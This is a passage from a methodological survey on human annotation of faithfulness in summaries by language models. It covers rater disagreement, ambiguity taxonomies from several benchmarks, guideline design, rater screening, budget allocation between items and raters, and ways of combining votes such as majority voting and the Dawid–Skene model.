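To find ambiguous sentences, the team can ask each side of a disagreement to restate the sentence in its own words. If the restatements differ and each verdict is right for its own reading, the sentence is ambiguous and neither side made a mistake.

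When raters disagree because some know more than others, a rater's reason cites something outside the source. A better-informed rater can confirm the fact, but the team still needs a rule on whether outside facts count as support.

The remaining disagreements are between people who understood the sentence the same way, knew the same facts and followed the same rule. Even then, a developer can often choose one standard for faithfulness and write it into the guidelines. Separate labels are worth the extra work when a single standard would discard a judgement that somebody needs.

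### Slips in published test sets

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, did some of this sorting on 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Each item has a document, a statement, and a label for whether the document supports the statement. Language models picked out 344 items whose labels looked doubtful. Two of the researchers examined each of these for about four minutes, judging whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about the item was debatable.

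At first the two researchers agreed on only 52.4% of these items. In 106 cases they disagreed about the model's reasoning although neither saw anything debatable, so one of them had probably made a mistake. After a second look, they classed 117 of the original labels as wrong and 159 items as ambiguous, and attributed the other 68 to model mistakes. So of the 276 items that were mislabeled or ambiguous, only 42% had an error that someone could simply correct.

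They sorted almost all of the ambiguous items into four types:

| Type | Share | The document | The statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 38% | Describes a fashion photographer called Richardson | Calls him Terry Richardson |
| Linguistic | 30% | Quotes a company on its offensive tweet: "It was a joke, and no offense was meant" | Says the company apologized |
| Knowledge | 20% | Lists the phonetic symbol ɲ among a language's consonants | Says the language has the Spanish ñ |
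| Numerical | 10% | Gives an average weight of 197.9 pounds | Says "around 198 pounds" |

Some of these need no category of their own. "Around 198" hardly seems debatable, and one line in the guidelines about rounding would settle it. Another line could cover whether a summary may complete a name. Such rules could resolve nearly half of the ambiguous items if the Richardson and weight examples are typical of their types, but no rule will settle whether "no offense was meant" is an apology.

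Wrong labels and ambiguous items affected how models ranked. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth once Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous items. On the ambiguous items alone, OpenAI's o1 scored 9.4 out of 100, far worse than tossing a coin. Seo and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks label such cases inconsistently. But an item entered this set only if a strong model had disagreed with its label, so other strong models were likely to do badly on it.

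Wrong and ambiguous items together made up 16% of the collection, but Seo and colleagues warn against applying that figure to the original benchmarks. They had already used a language model to discard about 42% of the examples, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept", as impossible to verify. Nobody inspected the other 1,405 items, where the models may have made the same mistakes as the original raters.

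### FaithBench's "benign" and "questionable" labels

A team can also give raters labels for unclear cases from the start. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had 11 annotators mark unsupported text in summaries by ten language models and label each marked stretch "unwanted", "benign" or "questionable". They chose source passages whose summaries had divided automatic detectors, so the dataset's error rates are higher than those in ordinary summaries.

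Benign text isn't in the source, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, and a reader would find it acceptable. For example, a summary might say "Joe Biden" where the source says "President Biden", or describe a university's student body as diverse when the source only gives figures on where students come from and how many belong to minorities. Text is questionable if the verdict may depend on whom you ask, such as "almost 3 hours" for a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes.

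These labels separate unclear cases from clear errors, but they don't identify the cause of a disagreement. Judging Biden's first name depends on what the rater knows, while judging "diverse" depends on what the rater thinks the word means, yet both are labeled "benign". To use the "questionable" label, raters also have to predict how other people would vote. A team with many "questionable" sentences would still have to work out whether it needed a rounding rule or an expert.

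Annotators first worked alone, and agreement was as low as zero in places. They then discussed their differences but did not have to reach a consensus. Afterward, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.748 for the consistent and unwanted classes, 0.679 when benign cases counted as consistent, and 0.58 when questionable cases formed a third class. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that agreement on the benign and questionable labels is low and that they need a better taxonomy.

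How developers count these labels can change how models rank. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of the ten models when only unwanted text counted against it, with an error rate of 49%. Counting questionable and benign text as well raised its rate to 84% and dropped it to joint seventh.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, left the two unclear classes, benign and questionable, out of their main scores. When they ran an automatic judge on these classes, it accepted 60% of the benign summaries and 43% of the questionable ones, compared with 87% of the consistent and 19% of the unwanted. The labels therefore carry some information despite the low agreement. However, the judge had seen the annotators' labels for other summaries of the same article, so its decisions may partly reflect their labeling habits.

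Unequal knowledge was a problem even in the pilot. Many passages used European sports terms that the annotators didn't know, and Bao and colleagues removed such passages instead of finding someone who knew the sports. That is a reasonable way to build a benchmark, but a developer whose users want summaries of sports news can't leave such passages out.

### VeriGray's decision tree

Ding and colleagues built the VeriGray dataset from FaithBench's documents. They removed contradictory and very short documents, discarded the old labels, and added summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. VeriGray has 412 summaries containing 2,044 sentences. Its main example comes from a golf article that stayed in FaithBench.

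Annotators follow a decision tree. They first ask whether the sentence states a fact, and then whether the document supports it. If the document supports it, they ask whether everything in the sentence has an equivalent in the document. If the document doesn't support it, they check for a contradiction and search the web for outside support. In the definitions below, $D$ is the document, $E$ is knowledge of the world, and $D \models s$ means that the sentence $s$ follows logically from the document.

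| Class | Definition | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | $D \models s$, and every event, relation and state in $s$ has an equivalent in $D$ | 61% |
| Implicitly supported | $D \models s$, but something in $s$ has no such equivalent | 13% |
| Contradicting | $D \models \neg s$ | about 3% |
| Dependent on outside knowledge | $D \not\models s$, but $D \cup E \models s$ | 9% |
| Fabricated | $D \not\models s$, $D \not\models \neg s$ and $D \cup E \not\models s$ | 12% |
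| Ambiguous | Different readings lead to different classes | under 1% |

The few remaining sentences state no facts, such as an offer to tell the reader more.

In the golf example, Jack Nicklaus's six green jackets in the document become six Masters victories in the summary. The summary sentence is true and the document doesn't contradict it, but the document alone doesn't imply it. The annotator finds the link between the jacket and the tournament on Wikipedia and has to record the page's address, so the sentence is labeled as depending on outside knowledge. Two raters who would have disagreed about whether the sentence is "supported" can both accept this label, and a developer can decide later whether such sentences are acceptable.

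That decision matters more for some models than for others. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 had the highest share of sentences that were either ambiguous or dependent on outside knowledge, at 16% each. Only 6% of GPT-5's sentences were clearly unfaithful, so its error rate could be from 6% to 22%, depending on how a developer counts the unclear ones. These figures are rough. If the 13 models contributed about equally, each wrote around 157 sentences, and the margin of error on 16% is about six points either way.

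Some cases are still borderline under these definitions. $E$ excludes knowledge of language, including how people use it to imply things. One rater may infer that the flood could have damaged the wiring because the passage mentions the inspection straight after the repair. This inference relies on how people write, so the sentence is implicitly supported. Another rater may infer the same thing from the fact that water damages wiring, in which case the sentence depends on outside knowledge.

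Ding and colleagues criticize FaithBench's labels as subjective and hard to apply consistently, and list four sentences they consider mislabelled. One of their corrections is convincing. A golf article says that five holes-in-one in a day equalled a record, and the summary says that one player tied the record with two. The summary is wrong, but two of the four annotators called the sentence questionable and one called it benign.

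Another correction is doubtful. In the source, Turkey says a jet "ignored warnings to leave its airspace", and the summary changes this to Syrian airspace. FaithBench's annotators unanimously labeled the change unwanted. Ding and colleagues call it ambiguous because of the word "its", but "its" most obviously refers to Turkey, and Syria comes up only in the next sentence. Four chosen examples also can't show how often FaithBench's labels are wrong.

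Two graduate students who had published on trustworthy AI labelled VeriGray after training and a quiz. Ding and colleagues give no agreement figure, so we don't know whether other people would apply VeriGray's definitions more consistently than FaithBench's. Two students in the same field may also share assumptions about what everyone knows. The students reviewed each other's labels and used language models to look for errors, but the models didn't check the ambiguous or outside-knowledge classes. A colleague corrected dozens of labelling errors, according to the acknowledgements.

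### How many sentences are ambiguous

VeriGray's figure of under 1% looks very low next to the 17% in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* by Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025). Professional linguists examined 770 sentences from summaries of city council meetings, and the final dataset classes 131 of them as ambiguous. Koupaee and colleagues count a sentence as ambiguous if it has several correct interpretations that lead to different verdicts on its faithfulness. They divide the causes into 16 types, most of them in three groups:

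| Group | Share of ambiguous sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reasoning | 29% | The source announces a street festival, and the summary says that some streets will be closed |
| Meaning | 29% | Restaurants must "post" calorie counts, which could mean on the wall or online |
| Context | 34% | The source describes a hypothetical cyberattack, and the summary presents it as a warning |

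Only the middle group resembles VeriGray's ambiguous class, and even that group includes vague claims and sentences that aren't statements. "Some streets will be closed" has one meaning, but raters may disagree about whether a street festival is enough evidence for it. A rule about inference would resolve that disagreement. The cyberattack sentence also has a clear meaning, and most guidelines could class it as unfaithful. Most of the gap between 17% and 1% therefore probably comes from the definitions, although meetings may well produce more ambiguity than news.

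The taxonomy is still useful as a checklist because it pairs examples that cause problems with similar ones that don't. In one summary, a university introduced "new laboratory safety guidelines and online registration for biology courses", and the guidelines could apply to every department or only to biology. In another, a mayor praises the people who built a library "and implemented the recycling program". Grammatically, the mayor could have implemented the program, but no sensible reader would think so.

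Annotators find it hard to agree on whether a sentence is ambiguous. Cohen's kappa for this judgement was only about 0.40 at first. It rose to about 0.73 after two experts reviewed both annotators' answers and made the final decision, but judgements made after seeing earlier answers aren't independent. A team that adds an "ambiguous" button without examples is likely to create a second source of disagreement.

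### Three psychiatrists and their standards

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, studied experts who disagreed despite sharing a detailed rubric. After 90 minutes of joint practice, three psychiatrists scored 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about mental health problems. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. They had no source to check the replies against, so the study didn't test faithfulness.

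The intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Agreement was lowest on "boundaries" (how clearly a reply explains the limits of an AI model), where alpha was −0.203. The psychiatrists' scores differed most for replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least for those about ADHD.

Jafari and colleagues attribute the negative alpha to a pattern in which "when one rater scored high, others systematically scored low". But a fixed difference in strictness can produce a negative alpha by itself. Suppose three raters give every reply the same score, one always 2, one always 3 and one always 4. Two scores for the same reply always come from different raters, while two scores drawn from the whole dataset do so only two thirds of the time. Observed disagreement is therefore 1.5 times expected disagreement, and alpha is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The intraclass correlation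 for boundaries was slightly above zero, so the psychiatrists' scores tended, if anything, to rise and fall together.

The individual scores fit this explanation. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries, while rater A gave 3s, 4s and 5s. In interviews, C said they gave high scores only to replies that explicitly reminded the user they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A required only that a reply suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

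Jafari and colleagues call this an irreducible conflict of values and doubt that discussion could resolve it. Part of it looks more like a missing rule. If the form had separate questions for whether the reply says it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help, A and C could answer both the same way. They would still disagree about whether a reply without the reminder is good enough, so it makes sense to keep their labels separate on that question. Averaging A's 4 and C's 2 would give a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's view.

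Jafari and colleagues also trace the disagreement to three clinical outlooks. Rater A looked first for possible harm, B asked whether the reply would lead someone to seek help, and C stressed cultural context. The interviews make this plausible, but they took place after the ratings, and people can construct a consistent philosophy in hindsight. The evidence for C's outlook is also inconsistent, because Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every factor but interpret C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 on the two harm factors as a sign that C saw the most harm. That would mean C considered nearly all the replies severely harmful, which seems unlikely. If 5 was the best score, C saw the least harm and was strict only on other factors.

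Mental health raters don't always disagree this much. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters reached an intraclass correlation of 0.82 on how far a model had recognised a user's delusions, but only 0.59 on its recommendations. Experts in *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had a kappa of 0.80 for whether a reply was soothing and 0.40 for whether it endorsed what the user had said. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), psychology students trained on a shared coding scheme reached at least 0.60 on every measure, though the paper notes that this isn't agreement with clinical experts. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but agreement depends on the question as well as the raters.

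Jafari and colleagues present their result as proof that qualified experts can disagree this much after joint training, and three raters are enough to prove that. But three raters can't show how common each outlook is among psychiatrists. With only one rater per outlook, we also can't tell whether a score reflects the outlook or that person's habits. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so we don't know how many of their scores would have changed on a second reading.

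Jafari and colleagues recommend asking raters to state their outlook before they start and storing the ratings by outlook. With several raters per outlook, researchers could test whether raters who share an outlook agree with each other more than with other raters.

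## Designing the judging task

If the psychiatrists had answered two questions about boundaries instead of one, they might have agreed on both. Teams make choices like this before rating begins, and these choices can affect agreement as much as the text itself does.

### How much text to judge at once

*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) found 44 papers in which people had evaluated long summaries. In 37 of them, raters judged the whole summary at once. *LONGEVAL* compared that method with a finer one on the same 120 summaries, each around 200 words long. Some were of science fiction stories from the SQuALITY dataset, and the rest were of biomedical articles from PubMed.

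For the whole-summary method, three raters scored each summary from 1 to 100 (SQuALITY) or from 1 to 5 (PubMed). For the finer method, the researchers split each summary at conjunctions and punctuation marks into pieces that were usually clauses. Three raters marked each piece as faithful or not, and a rater's score for the summary was the share of pieces they marked faithful. The table gives the standard deviation between raters' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale.

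| Summaries | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed, with copying restricted | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Part of the improvement comes from averaging over many clauses. If each rater accepted each clause of a 25-clause summary at random with probability 0.8, the standard deviation of their scores would be $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/25}$, or 8 percentage points, which is about what Krishna and colleagues measured. Raters who disagree about which clauses are wrong can still give the summary similar scores, so the table doesn't show that they found the same errors. Better evidence comes from a separate test with 50 planted errors and 50 unaltered clauses, in which raters were right 93% of the time and Fleiss' kappa was 0.71. But the planted errors were swapped names and negations, which are easier to spot than most.

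The third row is only weak evidence that rewording lowers agreement. The researchers stopped the models from copying six words in a row in half of their PubMed summaries, and the clause-by-clause spread was higher for these. However, the SQuALITY summaries are the most abstractive and have the lowest spread. The spread can also be higher because summaries contain more errors, which leaves more room for scores to differ.

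Judging every clause is slow, so Krishna and colleagues calculated the effect of having each rater judge a random half. The resulting scores ranked the summaries much as the full scores did (Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was 0.78 to 0.89), but the standard deviation between raters rose by 30 to 40%. Halving the number of independent judgements would by itself raise it by 41%. On PubMed, clause-by-clause scores varied more than whole-summary scores when raters judged 30% of the clauses or fewer.

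Judging only part of each summary works for averages over many summaries, but if one of a summary's 25 clauses is wrong, a rater who sees half of the clauses will miss the error half the time. Krishna and colleagues weren't worried about this because the models they tested made so many errors, but recent models make fewer.

Automatically highlighting the evidence in sources of several thousand words didn't save raters time overall. They took a median of 48 seconds per clause with highlights and 41 without, and were about equally accurate. Highlights helped only with the first few clauses, before raters knew the source. Of the five raters Krishna and colleagues questioned, three said that highlights couldn't replace reading the whole document, and two said they sometimes could.

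### The answers raters can choose

Tang and colleagues found that crowd workers agreed poorly on single summaries with all four answer formats. They also checked how reliably each format ranked the four summarizers. They split the workers' answers into two groups, used each group's answers to score every summarizer, and correlated the two sets of scores.

| How workers answered | Correlation, CNN/DailyMail | Correlation, XSum |
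|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 5 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Choose the most and least consistent of four | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Choose the most and least consistent, and rate the difference | 0.92 | 0.93 |

On CNN/DailyMail, the summarizers' average scores on the five-point scale ranged only from 3.86 to 4.02, so a few strict workers could change the order. Workers also tended to use different parts of the scale. Making them choose a best and a worst summary solved both problems. On XSum, the averages ranged from 2.79 to 3.43, and the scale did as well as the forced choice. Each correlation is based on only four summarizers, so small differences in the table mean little.

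A best-worst choice can't produce a faithfulness label. Raters must pick a worst summary even if all four are faithful, and the best of four bad summaries may still be unfaithful. Some designs therefore combine ratings with comparisons. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) simulates a method that divides one budget between thumbs-up ratings and pairwise comparisons. The simulation assumes that raters are right 75% of the time when rating and 85% when comparing, so a team should measure both accuracies on its own task before relying on the result.

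Comparisons are harder to interpret when raters can declare a tie. In *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization*, Cao, Dong and colleagues (2023) asked raters which of two summaries of the same XSum article was more faithful, and also let them call the two equally factual or equally non-factual. Fleiss' kappa was 0.31 for three raters judging a shared set of 50 pairs, and 0.62 on the pairs where all three chose a winner.

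Cao and colleagues suspect that the tie options lowered agreement. When both summaries had errors, some raters followed the instructions and chose the one with fewer, while others answered "equally non-factual". That may well explain the agreement of 0.31. Agreement was 0.62 on pairs with no tie votes, but this doesn't tell us how well raters would agree if they had only two answers, because removing every pair with a tie vote also removed every disagreement about whether there was a winner.

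The remaining pairs are also likely to be the easy ones. Suppose that on clear pairs each rater picks the better summary 90% of the time and otherwise calls a tie, while on close pairs each rater calls a tie 60% of the time. All three raters would choose a winner on 73% of the clear pairs but only 6% of the close ones. Cao and colleagues don't say how many of the 50 pairs remained, but 19 is the only number that fits their agreement figures. A fair test would require raters to choose a winner on all 50.

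Asking raters two questions would probably work better than giving them four options. They could first say whether each summary contains anything unsupported, and then which one has fewer errors. VeriGray's decision tree breaks up a hard choice in a similar way.

### Guidelines that impose a standard and guidelines that ask for a view

Tang's and Cao's raters still had to decide for themselves how much support was enough. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that a team should write either prescriptive guidelines, which settle such questions by imposing one standard, or descriptive guidelines, which openly ask raters for their own views.

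They gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people, who labelled each post as hateful or not:

| What the group received | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question as the second group, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

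The third group had a definition and an impersonal question, but its members agreed no better than people who gave their own opinions. Many faithfulness projects give their raters about as much guidance. Krishna and colleagues, for example, counted a statement as faithful if the source "heavily implied" it, and Cao and colleagues told raters to avoid outside knowledge "unless it is common sense". Neither rule settles how a rater should judge the claim that the flood may have damaged the library's wiring.

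A prescriptive guideline for faithfulness could read:

> Mark the sentence "supported" only if it must be true whenever everything in the source is true. You may rely on word meanings, arithmetic and rounding. Do not rely on any other fact missing from the source, even if you are certain of it. If the source only makes the sentence likely, mark it "not supported".

A descriptive one could read:

> Do you personally feel that the source backs up this sentence? Use what you already know, but do not look anything up. There is no right answer. If you relied on anything outside the source, say what it was.

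Under the first guideline, the wiring sentence and the steel magnate sentence are both "not supported", and a rater who accepts either has made a mistake. Under the second, raters will presumably split on both, and the split is an estimate of how similar readers would react. A prescriptive guideline could also accept reasonable inferences if it gives enough examples for raters to apply that rule consistently.

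Under a prescriptive guideline, disagreement shows that somebody misapplied the rules or that the rules have a gap, so kappa is a rough measure of quality. A low kappa under a descriptive guideline may accurately reflect differences of opinion. Röttger and colleagues note that a descriptive dataset may need dozens or even hundreds of raters per item to represent a population.

Most developers who need faithfulness labels want a model to behave in one specified way, so the prescriptive approach suits them better. It probably won't raise kappa as much as it did for hate speech. Raters who know the criteria are unlikely to miss anything in a tweet, but they can still overlook a sentence on page 40 of a long document.

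Someone also has to write the missing rules as the gaps become apparent. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record which rule they applied to each item. If two raters disagree and cite different rules, the team knows which rules conflict. If they cite the same rule, its wording may be the problem.

### Choosing and checking raters

A good record on a crowd platform is weak evidence that someone will read carefully. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (*A Needle in a Haystack*, 2022) recruited 200 workers on Mechanical Turk, each with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. The workers trained on examples and then judged three summaries on six qualities, including faithfulness. The last document contained an instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers, and 62 workers didn't follow it. Excluding them raised the average alpha from 0.25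 to 0.41.

Only 26 workers passed the test with at most one mistake. Of these, 12 finished a longer job of scoring 40 summaries. The whole process cost $514, or about $43 per remaining worker.

On the longer job, the best-matched pair of workers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, while the best pair among three researchers reached 0.27. Comparing best pairs favours the workers, because 12 people form 66 pairs and three people form only three. The job was to judge whether summaries contained the most important information, so these scores don't measure how well the workers checked faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues compared some of the workers' answers with expert judgements, found a weaker match than they had hoped, and concluded that the workers needed more training in judging correctness.

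A hidden instruction catches raters who aren't reading, but a rater can follow it and still miss a subtle error. To find out whether raters catch such errors, a team needs check items with known answers, like the planted errors that Pagnoni and colleagues used. Borderline sentences make good check items under a prescriptive guideline because its rules determine the answer. Under a descriptive guideline, a team should use only sentences that nobody disputes, or the test will select raters who share the team's opinions.

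Expertise can change the labels a great deal. In *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024), three groups judged 96 summaries that GPT and Claude models had written of amateur short stories. Workers on Mechanical Turk classed 97% of the summaries as faithful, freelancers on Upwork 64%, and the researchers 45%. The Mechanical Turk workers clearly missed many errors, though the lowest figure isn't necessarily the most accurate.

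Subbiah and colleagues advise against using Mechanical Turk to judge faithfulness. That seems too sweeping, since Dreyer and colleagues' workers, who had passed a test that most applicants fail, produced averages close to those of professional editors. A team can check whether its own raters are good enough by having a few experts label the same 50 items.

### More items or more raters

Once a team knows what one judgement costs, it has to decide how many raters should see each item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a Google study, reports that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a longer paper, gives the details.

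The researchers simulated tests that compare two models using human raters. The votes followed the patterns in real datasets on toxic comments, offensive language, chatbot safety and job-related tweets. Each test had $N$ items with $K$ human votes per item. Model A's answers followed the same pattern as the human votes, and model B's did too except for some random changes, so A was better by design. The researchers scored both models against the votes and compared the gap between their scores with the gap after mixing the two models' answers. They then looked for the smallest total budget, $N \times K$, that gave a statistically significant result.

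The best split between items and raters per item depended on the metric used to score the models. Accuracy uses only the most common answer for each item, so a 3–2 vote counts the same as a 5–0 vote. Total variation compares the full shares of votes, so it distinguishes the two. On the toxic comments, accuracy needed 2,500 votes, with one rater per comment. Total variation needed only 1,000 votes, but with 120 raters per comment. That covers only eight comments, which is probably too few to represent a website.

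Here are seven ways to allocate a budget of 2,500 votes. The middle columns show how often the better model came out ahead in the simulations based on toxic comments. The last column, calculated separately for faithfulness labels, gives the standard error, in percentage points, of a summarizer's estimated error rate.

| Raters per item | Items | A ahead on accuracy | A ahead on total variation | Standard error of error rate |
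|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 70% | 78% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 250 | 65% | 77% | 2.3 |
| 25 | 100 | 56% | 77% | 3.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 48% | 80% | 5.0 |
| 100 | 25 | 41% | 82% | 7.1 |
| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% | 11.2 |

For accuracy, one rater per item is clearly best. (Two models often tie on ten items, so the 23% at the bottom doesn't mean that B usually won.) For total variation, 250 raters per item do barely better than one at this budget, so the case for many raters is weaker here than Korn and Welty's general advice suggests.

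The last column shows why averages favour more items. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) points out that repeated ratings of one item share that item's difficulty, while ratings of different items are independent. If $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between items and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between votes on the same item, the squared standard error is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{NK}$$

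With a fixed budget, $NK$ is constant, and so is the second term. Extra raters only reduce $N$, which makes the first term larger. The table uses $\sigma_b^2 = 0.124$ and $\sigma_w^2 = 0.09$. These values follow from FRANK, where 31% of votes reported an error and 18% of rater pairs disagreed.

A team that also wants to know which sentences divide people could split its 2,500 votes. Collecting one vote on each of 1,500 sentences would give an error rate with a standard error of 1.2 points. The other 1,000 votes could come from 20 raters on each of 50 sentences, which is enough to tell an even split from a clear majority.

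All of these calculations treat votes as independent of who cast them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, dropped that assumption by resampling real raters along with their rating habits. In the toxicity data, the same people had rated comments in batches of 20, and accounting for this raised the number of votes needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

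This matters a lot for faithfulness projects, which often rely on two or three trained people. If raters' strictness varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, the estimated error rate from three raters has a standard error of at least $5/\sqrt{3}$, or 2.9 points, however many sentences they read.

The Google team's datasets all concern matters of opinion or interpretation, and the 2025 paper didn't test its recommendations on newly collected data. The simulated models also gave as many answers to each item as the raters did, unlike an automatic judge that returns one verdict. The paper's exact numbers may not carry over to faithfulness, but its finding that they depend on the metric should.

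### When the question shrinks

Many of these choices raise agreement by asking raters to judge less. For example, raters who check each clause will all accept that engineers have repaired the library's pipe, even though a reader may conclude from this that the library has reopened.

Subbiah and colleagues had three Upwork freelancers judge summaries of short stories sentence by sentence and told them to ignore sentences that interpret a story's themes. The reported kappa was 0.85, but the freelancers missed an error that is obvious once somebody points it out. One summary says that a man dreams of finding love. In the story, he asks a woman to be his valentine, and the ending reveals that he wants to cut out her heart and eat it.

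The kappa of 0.85 is hard to reconcile with the published counts. In 21 of the 35 summaries that the freelancers' votes marked as unfaithful, all three freelancers never rejected the same sentence. To reach that kappa, they would have had to unanimously reject about half the sentences in the other 14 summaries, and no freelancer could have rejected any sentence alone.

The three researchers judged whole summaries and at first agreed on only 46% of them, with a kappa of 0.27, but they found real errors that the freelancers had missed. They also missed 10 of the 21 summaries whose errors only two freelancers had caught, so neither method could replace the other. Because the researchers had more experience and motivation, we can't attribute the difference to the question alone.

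To test whether sentence-by-sentence judging misses misleading summaries, a team can take 50 summaries in which every sentence passed and ask new raters whether someone who read only the summary would come away believing anything the source doesn't support. Raters will probably agree poorly on that question, but they can write down each such belief, and the team can check it against the source. If several beliefs turn out to be unsupported, the main task needs another question. If none do, the true rate of misleading summaries among those that pass could still be as high as about 6%.

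The team should also count the items its rules exclude, such as commentary sentences or pairs with a tie vote. If a guideline excludes a fifth of the sentences, kappa measures agreement only on the rest, but users of the model will read the excluded sentences too.

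## Combining votes and scoring automatic judges against them

Each sentence receives several votes, but most uses of the data need a single label or number. If three of five raters accept the claim that the flood may have damaged the library's wiring, developers can record that vote in five common ways. Each rests on an assumption about the raters.

| Method | What the 3–2 vote becomes | What it assumes |
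|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | "Supported" | Raters are usually right and make their mistakes independently |
| Dawid–Skene model | A probability that depends on who voted which way | Each rater has steady error rates, and mistakes are independent |
| Expert adjudication | Whatever the expert decides | The expert applies the rule better than the raters |
| Soft label | "60% supported" | The five raters are a fair sample of careful readers |
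| "Unclear" class | "Unclear" | People can agree on which sentences are unclear |

### When a majority beats one rater

If raters each label 70% of sentences correctly and make their mistakes independently, a majority of three is right 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3), and a majority of five 84%. But if they all mislabel the same 30% of sentences, the majority does too, and voting doesn't improve accuracy.

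| Raters' mistakes | One rater | Three | Five | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70% | 78% | 84% | 100% |
| Half of them shared | 70% | 78% | 81% | 85% |
| All shared | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

In the middle row, 15% of the sentences mislead every rater and the remaining mistakes are independent. A team with three raters per sentence would hardly notice the difference from the top row until it paid for more raters and saw little improvement.

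On errors that most people overlook, such as the faulty pronouns in FRANK, a majority does worse than a single rater.

### Weighting raters by their record

Majority voting gives a careless rater the same weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied a medical version of this problem, in which several doctors record a patient's history and nobody knows the true answers. Their model estimates the true answers and each doctor's error rates together.

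It has two sets of unknowns. The share of items whose true label is $k$ is $\pi_k$, and $\theta_{j,k,l}$ is the probability that rater $j$ answers $l$ when the true label is $k$. A program can estimate them as follows:

1. Give every item its majority label.
2. Treat those labels as true, and count how common each label is and how often each rater gives each answer to items with that label.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability of each true label $z_i$ for every item. If $y_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s vote on item $i$, then

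$$P(z_i=k \mid \text{votes}) \;\propto\; \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$$

4. Go back to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the majority labels, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) works through step 3 for three raters and two labels. In the version below, the labels are "unfaithful" and "faithful", and 20% of sentences are unfaithful.

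| Rater | Rejects an unfaithful sentence | Rejects a faithful sentence | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Reject |
| B | 65% | 30% | Reject |
| C | 90% | 20% | Accept |

For "unfaithful", the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. For "faithful", it is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The probability that the sentence is unfaithful is therefore 0.00975/(0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, even though two of the three raters rejected it.

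Rater C's better record explains part of this result, and the rarity of unfaithful sentences explains the rest. If half of all sentences were unfaithful, the same votes would give a probability of 34%.

As models improve and errors become rarer, a 2–1 vote to reject a sentence becomes less reliable. If three raters are each right 90% of the time and a model makes an error in 5% of its sentences, a sentence that two raters reject and one accepts has only a 32% chance of being unfaithful. About two thirds of the "unfaithful" labels that majority voting assigns on 2–1 votes would therefore be wrong.

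The model can also use votes from biased raters. If a rater rejects far too many sentences, the model gives their rejections little weight and their acceptances a lot. A rater who accepts 90% of sentences whether or not they are faithful has no effect on the result. A rater who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, provided that most of the others are reliable enough for the model to distinguish the two.

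However, the model estimates each rater's accuracy only from agreement with the other raters. If three of five raters consistently overlook a certain kind of error, the model will probably treat their answer as the truth and rate the two who caught it as less accurate. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a dataset of names marked in text, where annotators tended to miss the same difficult names, which raised their agreement. Differences in standards cause a similar problem. If most raters accept likely inferences and a few don't, the model rates the strict ones as inaccurate and then gives less weight to their rejections of sentences with plain mistakes.

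### Experts who see each other's scores

The *SummEval* dataset is a good test of whether experts do better than crowd workers. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues had three experts and five crowd workers score each of 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on consistency with the article and three other qualities. The crowd workers' alpha was 0.49 and the experts' was 0.41, so the crowd looked slightly better on agreement alone.

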